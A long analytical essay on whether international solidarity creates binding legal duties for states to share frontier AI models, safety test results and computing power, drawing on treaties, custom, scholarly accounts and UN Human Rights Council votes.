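# Solidarity in international law and the binding force of promises to share the benefits of AI

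## How international law binds states, and who holds frontier AI

In international law, solidarity is the idea that states form a community whose members owe one another help and a fair division of burdens and benefits. Governments have appealed to it for decades over disasters, refugees and development aid. Governments and UN bodies now appeal to it over artificial intelligence (AI), because a handful of companies in very few countries train the most capable models. Lawyers disagree about whether solidarity creates any legal obligations.

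Suppose a state has no frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Its health ministry wants to run a foreign company's newest model in public hospitals. The government asks the company for its safety test results, including failures, and for access to the model at a price the country can afford. The company declines to share the results and quotes its usual commercial price. The government then writes to the company's home state, under whose law the company is organised, and claims that solidarity entitles it to both the results and affordable access.

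The home state's lawyers will ask which legal rule creates that entitlement. Their government might agree that the request is fair, and even grant it, without accepting that the law required it to.

### Where an international obligation comes from

No world parliament passes laws for states, so an obligation has to come from a recognised source. The standard list is in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations. The Court applies treaties, international custom and general principles of law. It uses earlier judgments and the writings of scholars only as aids to finding the rules. Under the working test in Crawford's *The sources of international law*, a proposed rule may count as international law if at least one of the recognised sources attests it. Crawford adds that the sources influence each other in practice, so they are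 less separate than the list suggests.

A treaty binds the states that agree to it. For example, states divide up the radio spectrum under the treaties of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, because signals cross borders and two neighbours that broadcast on the same frequency drown each other out. Treaties are the clearest source of obligation but also the easiest to stay out of, since a state that never joins a treaty has no obligations under it.

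Customary law is unwritten, and it can bind states that never signed anything. Under the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a rule is customary law if there is "a general practice that is accepted as law (opinio juris)". The Commission is a body of jurists who study and codify international law for the UN. Courts give weight to its texts, but the texts are not themselves law. The immunity of a visiting foreign president is customary law because host governments generally do not arrest such visitors and believe the law requires this restraint. A host government probably also rolls out a red carpet, as nearly every government does, but that practice is not customary law because nobody thinks international law requires it.

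Even an old custom can have disputed limits. The International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) reports that members needed a recorded vote in April to adopt a draft article on the crimes for which officials lose their immunity for official acts.

General principles of law are the least familiar source, and the one whose limits lawyers contest most. The Statute still has the phrase "civilized nations" here; the International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) replaces it with recognition by "the community of nations". The Commission adopted these twelve conclusions on second reading in April 2026. They describe two ways in which a principle can arise:

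- It can come from national legal systems. Someone who relies on such a principle must show, from a wide comparison that takes in the different regions of the world, that the principle is common to the various legal systems. It must then be compatible with the international system. The rule that a final judgment settles a case, so that the loser cannot bring the same claim again, is a standard example.
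- It may form within the international legal system itself. Here the community of nations must have recognised the principle as "intrinsic" to that system.

The UAE Mission to the UN objected to the second route in its comments on the Commission's draft. It argued that the test makes principles recognized this way hard to distinguish from customary law, since many customary rules could meet it. The distinction matters in practice because custom requires proof of what states actually do, and a claimant who lacks that proof has an obvious motive to call the same rule a principle instead. Still, the Commission accepts that general principles can be a basis for substantive rights and obligations, though it expects lawyers to turn to them mainly where other rules leave a gap.

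### Soft law, and three questions that people confuse

Much of what states write about AI falls outside all of these sources. Resolutions, declarations and pledges, including the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI, are soft law, which guides conduct but does not by itself create legal obligations.

Non-binding agreements may still have some legal effects, according to a United Nations report by Mathias Forteau, who leads the Commission's work on them. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, gives examples from the Commission's drafting committee, which he chairs. A non-binding agreement can help lawyers interpret a treaty, and it can bind a participant under that participant's own national law. A resolution with very wide support can also serve as evidence that states accept some practice as law. Soft law also varies in strength. Oyarzabal (2026), another member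 of the Commission, distinguished agreements that contain a mutual commitment from communiqués that contain only political declarations, and granted the agreements "some low degree of soft law normativity".

People arguing about promises to share AI tend to conflate three questions: whether a text is binding, whether it is precise enough to apply, and whether anyone can enforce it. A text can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

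Whether an agreement binds states depends on what they intended when they made it. Under the draft conclusions that Fife presented, and that the Commission provisionally adopted in June 2026, a clause declaring an agreement non-binding is "normally sufficient" to show that the states did not intend to be bound. But the rest of the text may contradict that clause, for instance by including a clause on settling disputes. Where the text is silent, lawyers weigh all the evidence, including the circumstances in which the states adopted the agreement and their conduct afterwards. An agreement's title does not settle the matter. The Court treated a memorandum of understanding as a binding treaty in a maritime dispute between Somalia and Kenya, and in a later case between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea it declined to treat a document titled "Convention" as one.

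A promise can be legally binding without being precise. One aim of the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance was to ensure that "the benefits of AI are shared by all", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Nobody meant that phrase as a legal commitment. If states copied it into a treaty, it would bind them, but a government that wants a model for its hospitals would still not know which benefits it could claim, from whom, by when or at what price. A judge could perhaps find a breach if a state shared nothing with anybody, but would otherwise have little to measure the state's conduct against.

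Even a binding rule can be hard to enforce. Under its Statute, the International Court of Justice can hear cases only between states, and only with their consent. States can consent by referring a particular dispute to the Court, joining a treaty that sends disputes there, or declaring in advance that they accept its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China has such a general declaration in force. A state can therefore break a binding rule without ever facing a court. It is still bound by the rule and responsible for the breach, and the injured state can demand performance and compensation or, under certain conditions, suspend some of its own duties in return. These remedies may be of limited use to a small state against a large one.

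Four imaginary clauses show how the answers come apart.

| Clause | Does it bind? | Is it precise? | Can a court hear a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration that all should share in the benefits of AI | No | No | No |
| The same words in a treaty that does not mention disputes | Yes | No | Only if both states consent some other way |
| A memorandum, expressly non-binding, promising safety test results within 30 days of a model's release | Normally no | Yes | No, since there is no legal duty to breach |
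| A treaty with the same 30-day promise that sends disputes to the Court | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Who holds the models and the computing power

The few companies that could be asked to share the benefits of AI are mostly in the United States and China. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI compared models using a combined index of capability. The strongest came from American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stood out among those that publish their models for anyone to download.

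Computing power, the stock of specialised chips that developers need to train and run models, is no more evenly spread. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72% of the AI computing power that has come into use since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other states together have less than a fifth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the United States also hosts 5,427 data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country. But the United States itself depends on a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

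China is a distant second. Epoch AI expects China's main chipmaker, Huawei, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as the American firm Nvidia. China's total computing power is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese developers also spend less on computing. Anthropic spent over ten times more in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

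A country that starts from nothing has much further to go than the runner-up, and the computing capacity it needs to catch up keeps growing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months. If a government buys one large batch of chips and then stops, its share of the world total will therefore shrink.

Figures by country also don't show who owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to the 72% above only by coincidence, since the 72% measures where the chips are, not who owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that a company with its head office in one country may build its data centers in another. Owning chips is different from using them, since the big cloud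 companies also run models that OpenAI and Anthropic developed.

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a state without a frontier developer can run these models without going through those companies. Their value to the state depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

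*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. The private figure probably deserves more weight, because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not.

A six-month-old model may be good enough for the hospitals if the country has the chips to run it. But the supply of such models depends on companies, which decide for each model whether to publish its weights. Alibaba, for example, published the weights of a large Qwen model in July 2025 and then offered Qwen 3.6 Plus in spring 2026 only as an internet service. A country also cannot learn from an older model's weights what a developer found when it tested its newest model.

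Governments are poorly placed to fill that last gap among themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border exchange of risk information was among the clearest weaknesses. Public information may miss confidential channels between allies, but those channels would not benefit a state outside the alliances.

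Governments' requests reflect the shortage of means. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the UN dialogue of July 2026. ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

International law places most of its duties on states, but companies own the frontier models, the unpublished test results and most of the chips. A government that wants a frontier model for its hospitals would therefore have to make any claim under international law against the developer's home state. That state can regulate the developer, but it usually doesn't own the model or the test results.

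## What solidarity means in international law

International lawyers have no agreed definition of solidarity, so a government that asks for a frontier model in the name of solidarity has to say what it means. Karageorgiou and Noll (2025), in *It Is the Best of Times; It Is the Worst of Times*, introduce twelve chapters on the subject and conclude that no single concept covers them all. They think any attempt to extract one would produce a false universality. That is probably too pessimistic for the narrower topic of solidarity between states, where the main accounts overlap a good deal. But scholars disagree about whether the receiver must give something in return and whether the giver must make a sacrifice, and a request to share AI raises both issues.

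### Mutual duties or sacrifice

MacDonald (1996), in *Solidarity in the Practice and Discourse of Public International Law*, traces the idea of solidarity to Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist who wrote in 1758 that each nation must do all it can for the happiness of the others. Vattel thought states could not bargain this duty away, but he considered it moral rather than legal. In the late nineteenth century, European states used solidarity to justify colonial rule as a "civilizing mission".

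MacDonald, then a judge at the European Court of Human Rights, calls solidarity "first and foremost a principle of cooperation". States follow it when they aim, together or separately, for a result that benefits every state, or at least does no grave harm to other states' interests. The second option makes the definition considerably weaker. A home state that pays for foreign hospitals to use its companies' AI models clearly satisfies it, but arguably so does one that gives nothing away and only stops its companies from seriously harming other countries.

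MacDonald also insists that solidarity places duties on every member of the community, including the poorest. In 1974 the UN General Assembly called for a New International Economic Order, in which developed countries would actively help developing ones. MacDonald thinks the Assembly misapplied the principle: "By definition, solidarity cannot impose a one-sided obligation". Part of his argument is that, politically, no developed state would willingly recognise a general legal duty that bound only developed states. That may well explain why such a duty wins little acceptance, but it does not show that the duty would fall outside solidarity.

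MacDonald's better evidence comes from Raimund Schütz, who studied the practice of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and several international organisations. Schütz found that they had recognised solidarity rights only where both sides had obligations. For example, recipients had to supply natural resources, use the money efficiently or complete particular development projects. These duties did not have to match the help in value. MacDonald asks only for a balance of long-term interests, and he expects richer states to be better placed to help.

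Wolfrum (2013), in *Solidarity*, gives more weight to what the giver loses. He calls solidarity a structural principle, one that shapes how a whole body of rules is built, and in the title of an earlier essay he called it an "emerging" one. A legal system that only kept states from interfering with each other would have no place for it. In his view, solidarity gives the law a mission to promote social justice among states. He identifies three aspects of it: states pursue common objectives together, they may have different obligations while doing so, and they may act to benefit particular states.

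Wolfrum also distinguishes "self-centred" from "altruistic" solidarity. In self-centred solidarity, a state may have to "sacrifice, or at least limit, its individual interests" for the community, but it shares in the result. One of his examples is collective security, in which states act together to defend a peace that benefits them all. Altruistic solidarity benefits a particular group of states or even a single state, although Wolfrum adds that the community gains in the long run. A generous act counts as solidarity only if the international community has accepted the recipient's interest as its own.

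Wolfrum and MacDonald differ most over trade. World trade law rests on reciprocity, so a state lowers its tariffs in return for others lowering theirs, but it allows rich states to give developing countries better terms without asking for the same back. Wolfrum treats these preferences as altruistic solidarity. MacDonald thinks earlier versions of them failed, because the gap between rich and poor countries widened from the 1960s to the 1980s in spite of them, and he concludes that lawyers should rethink the idea of solidarity as preference. But a policy can fail and still be an act of solidarity. Both also discuss trade between Europe and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states. Wolfrum cites it as an exception to reciprocity, while MacDonald cites an earlier treaty on that trade as an example of a right that came with duties on both sides.

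Abdul Koroma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, also speaks of an emerging structural principle but makes a stronger claim for it. In the central passage, quoted by Gorobets (2022) in *Solidarity as a Practical Reason*, he writes that solidarity often forbids states certain activities and, in a growing number of contexts, "establishes concrete duties on States to carry out certain measures" for the common good. The passage does not make these duties depend on what the receiver returns or what the giver loses. Koroma also extends solidarity from states to peoples. According to Wolfrum, he holds that outsiders who protect a population from its own government should act out of the international community's solidarity with that population, not from one state's claim to be superior to another.

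### A reason behind the rules, and a guide to reading them

Gorobets, a legal philosopher, examines the function of solidarity rather than offering his own definition. He treats it as a practical reason, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of an action. States have many such reasons and weigh them differently. A government may feel that it should admit refugees but fear the political unrest that could follow. In his view, people have law so that they can act together without first settling such disagreements.

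Gorobets uses taxes as an example. Some people would contribute to their community because they think it right, but their neighbours might not. A tax law requires everyone to pay, including those who think the tax unfair. Solidarity may have motivated the legislature, but the taxpayer now pays because the law requires it. Gorobets calls this pre-emption, meaning that the rule replaces the reasons behind it.

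Gorobets classes solidarity as a moral and political ideal that helps to justify the law. Lawyers call such ideals "principles", but they also use the word for very different things. Some principles are ordinary rules with a grander name, such as the ban on using force. Others, such as proportionality, bind states without specifying exactly what they must do. Others are values that the law protects, such as human dignity. Solidarity does not require any particular conduct, and Gorobets sees hardly any legal consequence for a state that ignores it. By contrast, a state that takes disproportionate countermeasures against another may break the law just by doing so.

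MacDonald and Wolfrum point to the many treaties that reflect solidarity, but Gorobets argues that states needed those treaties because solidarity did not bind them without rules. He does expect states to fall back on solidarity where rules are missing or weak, which may explain why governments appeal to it so often when they discuss AI.

Casla and Sandner (2024), in *Solidarity as Foundation for Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, propose a more practical use for solidarity, as a guide to interpreting rights such as those to health care and social security. They focus mainly on solidarity within a society, which they describe as a web of support, "of give and take", in which people share burdens and benefits. Individuals contribute within their means, and the state may compel them to do so through taxes. They do not accept solidarity between states as a legal principle of human rights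 law.

A guide to interpretation can also work against the person who claims a right. Casla and Sandner cite a case in which the European Court of Human Rights relied on "social solidarity" against a Romanian prisoner. The prison had stopped him from attending a religious service outside because he might have brought Covid-19 back to other inmates. In a dispute over AI, a court would first need a treaty promise to interpret, such as one of "appropriate access". It could then use solidarity to read the promise generously or to excuse a state that withheld a dangerous model from everybody.

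### What the accounts have in common

Four elements recur in these accounts: a community, an aim its members share, some division of burdens and benefits, and help for weaker members. The community is the most problematic. A draft UN declaration on solidarity defines it as an expression of unity, but it is not obvious what unites a state that trains frontier models with one that cannot afford them. Gorobets discusses the philosopher Kurt Bayertz's objection that people normally show solidarity with a particular group they belong to, and that if the group includes everyone in the world, solidarity becomes hard to distinguish from a general moral duty to help. If the group is smaller, such as a military alliance, the claim is stronger, but the country with the underequipped hospitals may not be a member.

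Noll is more pessimistic still. In his chapter of the volume he edited with Karageorgiou, he argues that solidarity among nineteenth-century workers depended on communal life and work, which AI and digitalisation undermine, and he denies that solidarity has a digital future. But his argument is about societies. States never had that kind of communal life and work, and a shared danger may be enough to unite them.

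### Charity, bargains, equity and benefit-sharing

People who give to charity decide whether to give, to whom and for how long, and they don't have to share a community or an aim with the recipient. MacDonald says that solidarity is "neither charity nor welfare" and that technology transfer under environmental treaties is not a donation, because the industrialised states are meeting an obligation and the recipients owe cooperation in return. For the recipient, the difference between solidarity and charity may be less clear. Frédéric Mégret, another contributor to the volume by Karageorgiou and Noll, finds that solidarity can also be unwelcome because it leaves the recipient with a burden of gratitude.

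In an ordinary bargain, each side gives because of what it gets from the other, and a state with nothing to offer is left out. Under solidarity, a state's contribution depends instead on the common aim and the state's capacity. MacDonald's account is the closest to a bargain because he wants duties on both sides. But these duties are owed to the community as well as to the giver, and a poor country can fulfil them without giving back what the help is worth. Danio Campanelli, quoted by Gorobets, makes the same point more loosely when he says that solidarity appears to be "something more than mere cooperation or reciprocity".

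Equity is fairness in a legal decision. Two hostile neighbouring states can ask a court to divide a stretch of sea equitably, and the court can do so even though they share no aim. Some scholars in MacDonald's survey compare solidarity with equity but regard fairness as only one part of solidarity. A party can rely on solidarity to claim a share in the first place, whereas equity helps to divide something between parties who already have a claim to it.

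Fair and equitable benefit-sharing is a narrower idea with its own place in treaties. Elisa Morgera's *The Need for an International Legal Concept of Fair and Equitable Benefit Sharing* (2016) treats it as a process through which the parties build a partnership. Together they decide what the benefits are, economic or otherwise, and how to allocate them among states and other groups, with particular attention to the vulnerable. If a donor gave a ministry its leftover computing time and the ministry had no say in the choice, that would not be benefit-sharing in this sense, however large the gift.

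Benefit-sharing also usually starts from a particular resource or activity. If a developer had trained its model on a country's hospital records, the country could ask for a share of the benefits because it had supplied something valuable, without needing to mention solidarity. A country that had supplied nothing would be more likely to need solidarity as its argument.

### Four test cases

The four invented cases below show how far the definitions agree. None of these scholars discusses such cases, so the verdicts are inferred from their definitions.

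| Case | MacDonald | Wolfrum | Koroma | Gorobets | Casla and Sandner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer sells a foreign health ministry access at market price | No | No | No | No | No |
| A state donates computing time and expects a vote in a UN election | Doubtful | Probably not | Unclear | No | Probably not |
| States pool test results because all face the same danger | Yes | Yes, self-centred | Yes | Depends on their reasons | Yes |
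| A rich state shares at a loss with a state that can return nothing | Only if the recipient takes on duties | Yes, altruistic, if the community has adopted the aim | Probably | Yes, as a moral reason | Probably |

A commercial sale may do the hospitals more good than a small gift would, but it isn't solidarity on any of these accounts, because the developer gives up nothing and shares no aim with the ministry beyond the exchange. MacDonald's definition comes closest to including it, since both countries benefit and no other state suffers grave harm. But his definition concerns the aims of states, and the developer is a company that wants revenue.

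For Gorobets, the giver's reason is decisive, so a government that donates computing time to win a vote is not acting out of solidarity. Wolfrum allows the giver to gain, but only through its share in a common result, and a vote is a private reward. Koroma's test is whether the act serves the common good, and the donation might do so whatever the donor wanted in return.

MacDonald's position is less clear. One of the duties on his list, supplying natural resources, looks a lot like payment. He also concedes that the European Community's funds for poorer members "could be seen as side-payments" for accepting closer integration, but still counts them as serving the common good. A vote for somebody's candidate serves no comparable shared project, so he would probably not count payment for such a vote as solidarity, though the distinction is a fine one.

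Suppose that states pool their test results on AI models, and the tests show that a new model can help attackers shut down hospital networks, which every state in the pool has. The states have a common aim, make mutual contributions and all benefit. But the states that can test frontier models also take a risk, because they would be revealing the failures of their own companies' products. Sally Scholz, in the volume by Karageorgiou and Noll, argues that solidarity requires people to share such risks equitably as well as act together.

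Only Gorobets's approach leaves room for doubt. If each government joins purely to protect itself, self-interest is enough to explain its decision. Solidarity is the reason when a government contributes more than its own safety requires. If a treaty obliged the states to pool their results, the treaty would be their reason for doing so.

**The loss-making gift.** The accounts differ on this case. For Wolfrum, the gift is a plain example of altruistic solidarity, provided that the community of states has adopted its aim, for instance by agreeing that poorer countries should have access to AI for health care. Vattel would agree without requiring a shared aim. In the formula that Gorobets quotes, a state owes another what it owes itself, as far as the other really needs the help and the giver can provide it without neglecting its own duties. Casla and Sandner ask members to contribute only within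 their means, which suggests that a member with no means still belongs.

For MacDonald, the answer depends on what "return nothing" means. A state that accepted no duties would fall outside his definition. But a state with no money can still keep the model secure, spend any grant properly and report the errors its doctors find, and duties like these would probably satisfy him. The government in the hospital example would therefore strengthen its case by offering incident reports along with its request. This would meet MacDonald's condition without weakening the case under the other accounts.

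The concept of solidarity is precise enough to exclude a sale and to include a pooled defence against a common danger. It is least settled where a country asks for expensive help and has little to give in return, as most states that want access to frontier AI would. None of the definitions sets an amount, so even a home state that fully accepted Wolfrum's view would not know how much it owed the hospitals.

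MacDonald's own example from German law illustrates the gap. The states of Bremen and Saarland had such large deficits that the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the federation and the other states had to assist them. The ruling rested on a long-standing principle of loyalty within the federation, which MacDonald regards as a developed form of solidarity. But the court did not prescribe the measures, and suggested options ranging from transfer payments to redrawing the states' borders. The legislation that followed set the sum of DM 3.4 billion.

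## Whether solidarity is a binding rule

A home state could accept all these definitions and still refuse the health ministry's request, because defining solidarity does not make it a legal duty. The ministry would have to show that solidarity is found in a treaty, in customary law or among the general principles of law.

### The word in treaties

The UN Charter does not contain the word "solidarity". Other treaties do, but its legal force depends partly on whether it appears in the operative articles, which set out what the parties must do, or in the preamble, which explains why they made the treaty. In its 1966 judgment on South West Africa, the International Court of Justice described the Charter's preamble as the moral and political basis for the articles that follow, and held that considerations of this kind are not in themselves rules of law.

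Supporters of solidarity sometimes overstate its place in treaty preambles. Virginia Dandan, a UN expert who drafted a declaration on solidarity in 2017, wrote that the preamble to the 1951 Refugee Convention affirms solidarity. Her successor, Okafor (2023), corrected this in *Revised draft declaration on human rights and international solidarity*, noting that the Convention affirms international cooperation, "not international solidarity per se". The preamble to the Convention on the Rights of the Child does mention solidarity, but only as one of the ideals in whose spirit adults should raise children.

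*Towards a Recognition of the Right to International Solidarity* (2026) has the most convenient list of operative articles. It is a brief by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups that campaigns for the declaration. The main articles on the list vary considerably in strength.

| Article | What it provides | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, Article 23 | Principles of solidarity and friendly relations "shall govern relations between States" | African states |
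| Charter of the Organization of American States (OAS), Article 30 | Members, inspired by solidarity, pledge a united effort for social justice and development | States of the Americas, including the United States |
| UN Convention to Combat Desertification, Article 3 | Parties "should" improve cooperation in a spirit of international solidarity | Nearly all states |
| Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Article 80 | Solidarity and a fair sharing of responsibility govern asylum and migration policy | EU members |

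The African Charter has the firmest wording, but neither the United States nor China can join it. In the best-known case on Article 23, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda had breached the article by occupying part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That decision makes the article a rule against attacking a neighbour, and nobody has yet turned it into a duty to share anything.

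The OAS Charter is more relevant to a ministry in Latin America because it binds the United States, where most frontier developers are. Article 38 does not mention solidarity, but it also requires members to extend the benefits of science and technology to one another by encouraging the exchange of knowledge. They need to do so only in accordance with existing treaties and national laws. An export control is a national law, so the United States could restrict exports of a model and argue that it had kept its promise. It could also argue that it encourages exchange by letting its companies sell abroad.

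CIVICUS also lists the part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that governs the deep seabed, though that part never uses the word "solidarity". One can fairly call its scheme for sharing mining proceeds an act of solidarity, but the states that joined owe what its detailed articles require, whatever the scheme is called. None of these texts obliges a home state to hand over an AI model or its test results.

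### A declaration that is still a draft

Supporters have spent two decades trying to fill the gap with a UN declaration. Kamradt, in *Solidarity as a Human Right* (2024), traces the project to 2005, when the UN Commission on Human Rights created the post of independent expert on human rights and international solidarity and asked for a draft declaration. In a 2004 working paper for the UN, Rui Baltazar Dos Santos Alves had already found the expression "rights of solidarity" too vague.

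The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states elected by the General Assembly, replaced the Commission in 2006. Dandan, the second holder of the post, annexed a first proposal to a report the Council received in 2014. Five regional consultations followed, in Geneva, Addis Ababa, Panama City, Suva and Doha. In February 2017 she brought six legal experts together to review the text.

The experts disagreed about whether anyone could enforce the right to solidarity in court. Dandan told the UN Human Rights Council that some of them struggled to imagine a case. Two others suggested that a case could come from a civil society group targeted by its government for taking foreign money, or from people prosecuted for helping migrants. In both examples a government obstructs somebody else's solidarity, so neither would help a ministry that wants another government to provide something.

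Dandan replied that the law could come later. When states adopt a resolution, they agree on its principles, which they may then turn into practice and "ultimately, rules of international law". This fairly describes how some customary rules have formed. But it is an argument for adopting the declaration, and it suggests that the rule does not exist yet.

Okafor revised the text in 2023. In Article 1 he defines international solidarity as "an expression of unity" that gives peoples and individuals the benefits of a fair and peaceful world order, protects their human rights and makes development sustainable. He also calls it "a central principle in contemporary international law". Article 2 divides it into three kinds:

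- Preventive solidarity covers actions to safeguard human rights, in which states, companies and others fully respect their existing commitments under international law.
- Reactive solidarity is the response to global challenges such as health emergencies, disasters, climate change and poverty. AI is not on the list, although the list is open-ended.
- International cooperation means that states and others work together on human rights with "common but differentiated responsibilities", so that all share the duty but owe different amounts.

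The right belongs to individuals and peoples, who may claim it "without jurisdictional limitation", meaning against other states as well as their own. The health ministry therefore would not hold the right and would have to claim it on behalf of its patients.

Article 6 requires states to respect, protect and fulfil the right. Companies and other non-state actors must respect it, partly by providing an accessible way to receive and answer "solidarity demands" from civil society, trade unions, indigenous peoples and other groups. A frontier developer would have to reply to such a demand but could refuse it.

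Article 8 deals with putting the right into effect, and its verbs differ in force. States "may" give the right full effect through laws and budgets. They "should" create indicators to measure what they do. They "shall" ensure that their own conduct and that of non-state actors does not harm human rights, in accordance with the human rights treaties they have joined. Kamradt reads this last clause as a standard of due diligence, a duty to make reasonable efforts. But on technology, the subject the ministry cares about, Okafor wrote only that states and others "can pursue solidarity agreements" to make technology, finance and infrastructure easier to obtain, which they can already do.

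So even if states copied the revised text into a treaty, the ministry would gain little from Article 8 beyond protection against harm. It would do better to rely on Article 6's general duty to "fulfil" the right, but nobody has still said how much a state must do. In any case, Okafor asked the Council for "a non-binding instrument".

Okafor answers the charge of vagueness by arguing that established rights vary widely in precision, and that some broad ones become definite once courts break them into parts. The right to a fair trial, for example, now has many well-known components. Solidarity could develop the same way, and Okafor thinks it already has in two settings. One is access to Covid-19 vaccines, for which he cites the World Health Organization's call to action of April 2020. The other is the case of Cédric Herrou, a French farmer whom the authorities had prosecuted for helping migrants.

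Neither example is as strong as he suggests. The call to action launched a voluntary partnership. In Herrou's case the French Constitutional Council relied on fraternity, a principle of France's own constitution. He is still right that a principle that starts out vague can become a legal right. But the right to a fair trial became precise because courts had binding treaties and constitutions to apply, and solidarity would need the same.

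Campaigners expected the declaration to pass in 2026. In a 2025 resolution, the Human Rights Council asked the expert to hold four more consultations, and CIVICUS's *Key highlights* welcomed the resolution as a roadmap to adoption by the General Assembly the following year. The United Nations' *Consultation 3* (2026) lists the third consultation for 12 February in Geneva. In its March 2026 brief, CIVICUS still listed June as the month when the Council would receive the final text for adoption.

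That did not happen. At the June session the current expert, Cecilia Bailliet, presented the UN Human Rights Council (2026) with a report on peace and solidarity. She had earlier chaired the group that advised Okafor on his revision. In July the Council renewed her mandate for three years and asked her to hold further informal consultations between September 2026 and April 2027. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions* (2026), she is then to submit the revised draft to the Council's sixty-fifth session, which should fall in mid-2027. Neither the Council nor the General Assembly has yet voted on any version of the declaration.

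### Practice without acceptance as law

The Council has, however, voted many times on the resolutions that keep the project going, and these votes are the best available evidence of whether states think the law requires solidarity. The July 2026 renewal passed by 29 votes to 16, with one abstention. Most of the Council's business is less divisive. According to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026), only three of 28 texts went to a recorded vote.

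The UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025) gives a full roll call for the previous year's resolution on solidarity. The votes are listed below by UN regional group.

| Regional group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 11 | 1 (Morocco) | 1 (Kenya) |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 3 (Cyprus, Japan, South Korea) | 0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6 | 0 | 2 (Chile, Costa Rica) |
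| Eastern Europe | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 6 | 1 (Iceland) |
| Total | 27 | 16 | 4 |

No state from either European group voted in favour. The majority is also smaller than in earlier votes, which were 32 to 14 (UN Human Rights Council, 2010) and 33 to 14 (UN Human Rights Council, 2015). Part of the change came from Morocco and Kenya, which both voted for *Human rights and international solidarity* (UN Human Rights Council, 2016), but by 2025 Morocco voted against and Kenya abstained.

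China voted in favour in 2025. The United States was not a member and did not vote. China's support is less useful to the ministry than it looks, because its delegate praised solidarity as a tool for tackling migration, racism and violence against women but did not say that China had a legal duty to anyone.

States help each other, but the biggest donors are among those who most firmly deny a legal duty to do so. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council recognised an "overwhelming manifestation of solidarity" by states and others, which it described as common practice at every level. The European Union and its members provide 42% of all official development assistance. In July 2025 the EU reminded the Council of its aid, then stated that "a right to international solidarity" has "no basis in international law". It also declined to support a resolution that aimed to make solidarity a foundational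 principle of international law. Japan accepted solidarity's importance "from a political and moral perspective" but denied that international law had established it. These governments give aid much as they roll out a red carpet for a visiting president, without thinking the law requires it.

Cuba, which sponsors the resolutions, answered that the world's peoples have "a right to show and receive solidarity". Its delegate argued that solidarity and cooperation solve human rights problems better than punishment or intervention, and that the states questioning whether the subject belongs on the agenda are the ones that promote confrontation. These are policy arguments, and in the official summary the delegate cites no treaty or customary rule.

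Some of Cuba's supporters went further. Ethiopia called solidarity "a legal and practical necessity", Algeria described it as a moral and legal responsibility, and South Africa described it as a duty that states should carry out unconditionally. These statements count as evidence of opinio juris, the belief that a practice is legally required. However, most come from states that expect to gain from the duty, and a general rule also needs acceptance from the states it would burden. Algeria is a partial exception, because it said in the same speech to the Council that it had just pledged $1 billion for development projects in Africa.

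A vote in favour does not prove such a belief either. Mexico, which had abstained in 2016, was one of the 27 states that voted for the 2025 resolution, but it explained that solidarity "was not an established principle of international law or international human rights law". Chile, which abstained, saw no sound legal basis for treating solidarity as a right and worried that a right of "peoples" would dilute human rights.

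The EU developed that last objection when it voted against the renewal in 2026. It argued that human rights are rights individuals hold against states, and that a separate right to solidarity could shift attention from each government's responsibility to its own population. This worry is reasonable when a government blames foreigners for its own failures, but it has less force when a country's hospitals lack something that only foreigners can supply.

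The same states were blunter about technology. At the same 2025 meeting, the Council adopted a resolution on access to medicines and vaccines by 32 votes to none, with 15 abstentions. Speaking for the EU, Spain insisted that transfers of technology and know-how must be "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms" and that the text set no precedent. It had also asked the sponsors to delete "unhindered" before "access" because the word might imply obligations beyond existing law. Colombia regretted the insistence on voluntary transfer, and Indonesia argued that transfers could not depend on a purely voluntary approach. A request for AI models would probably divide states in much the same way, perhaps more sharply, because AI raises security fears that vaccines do not.

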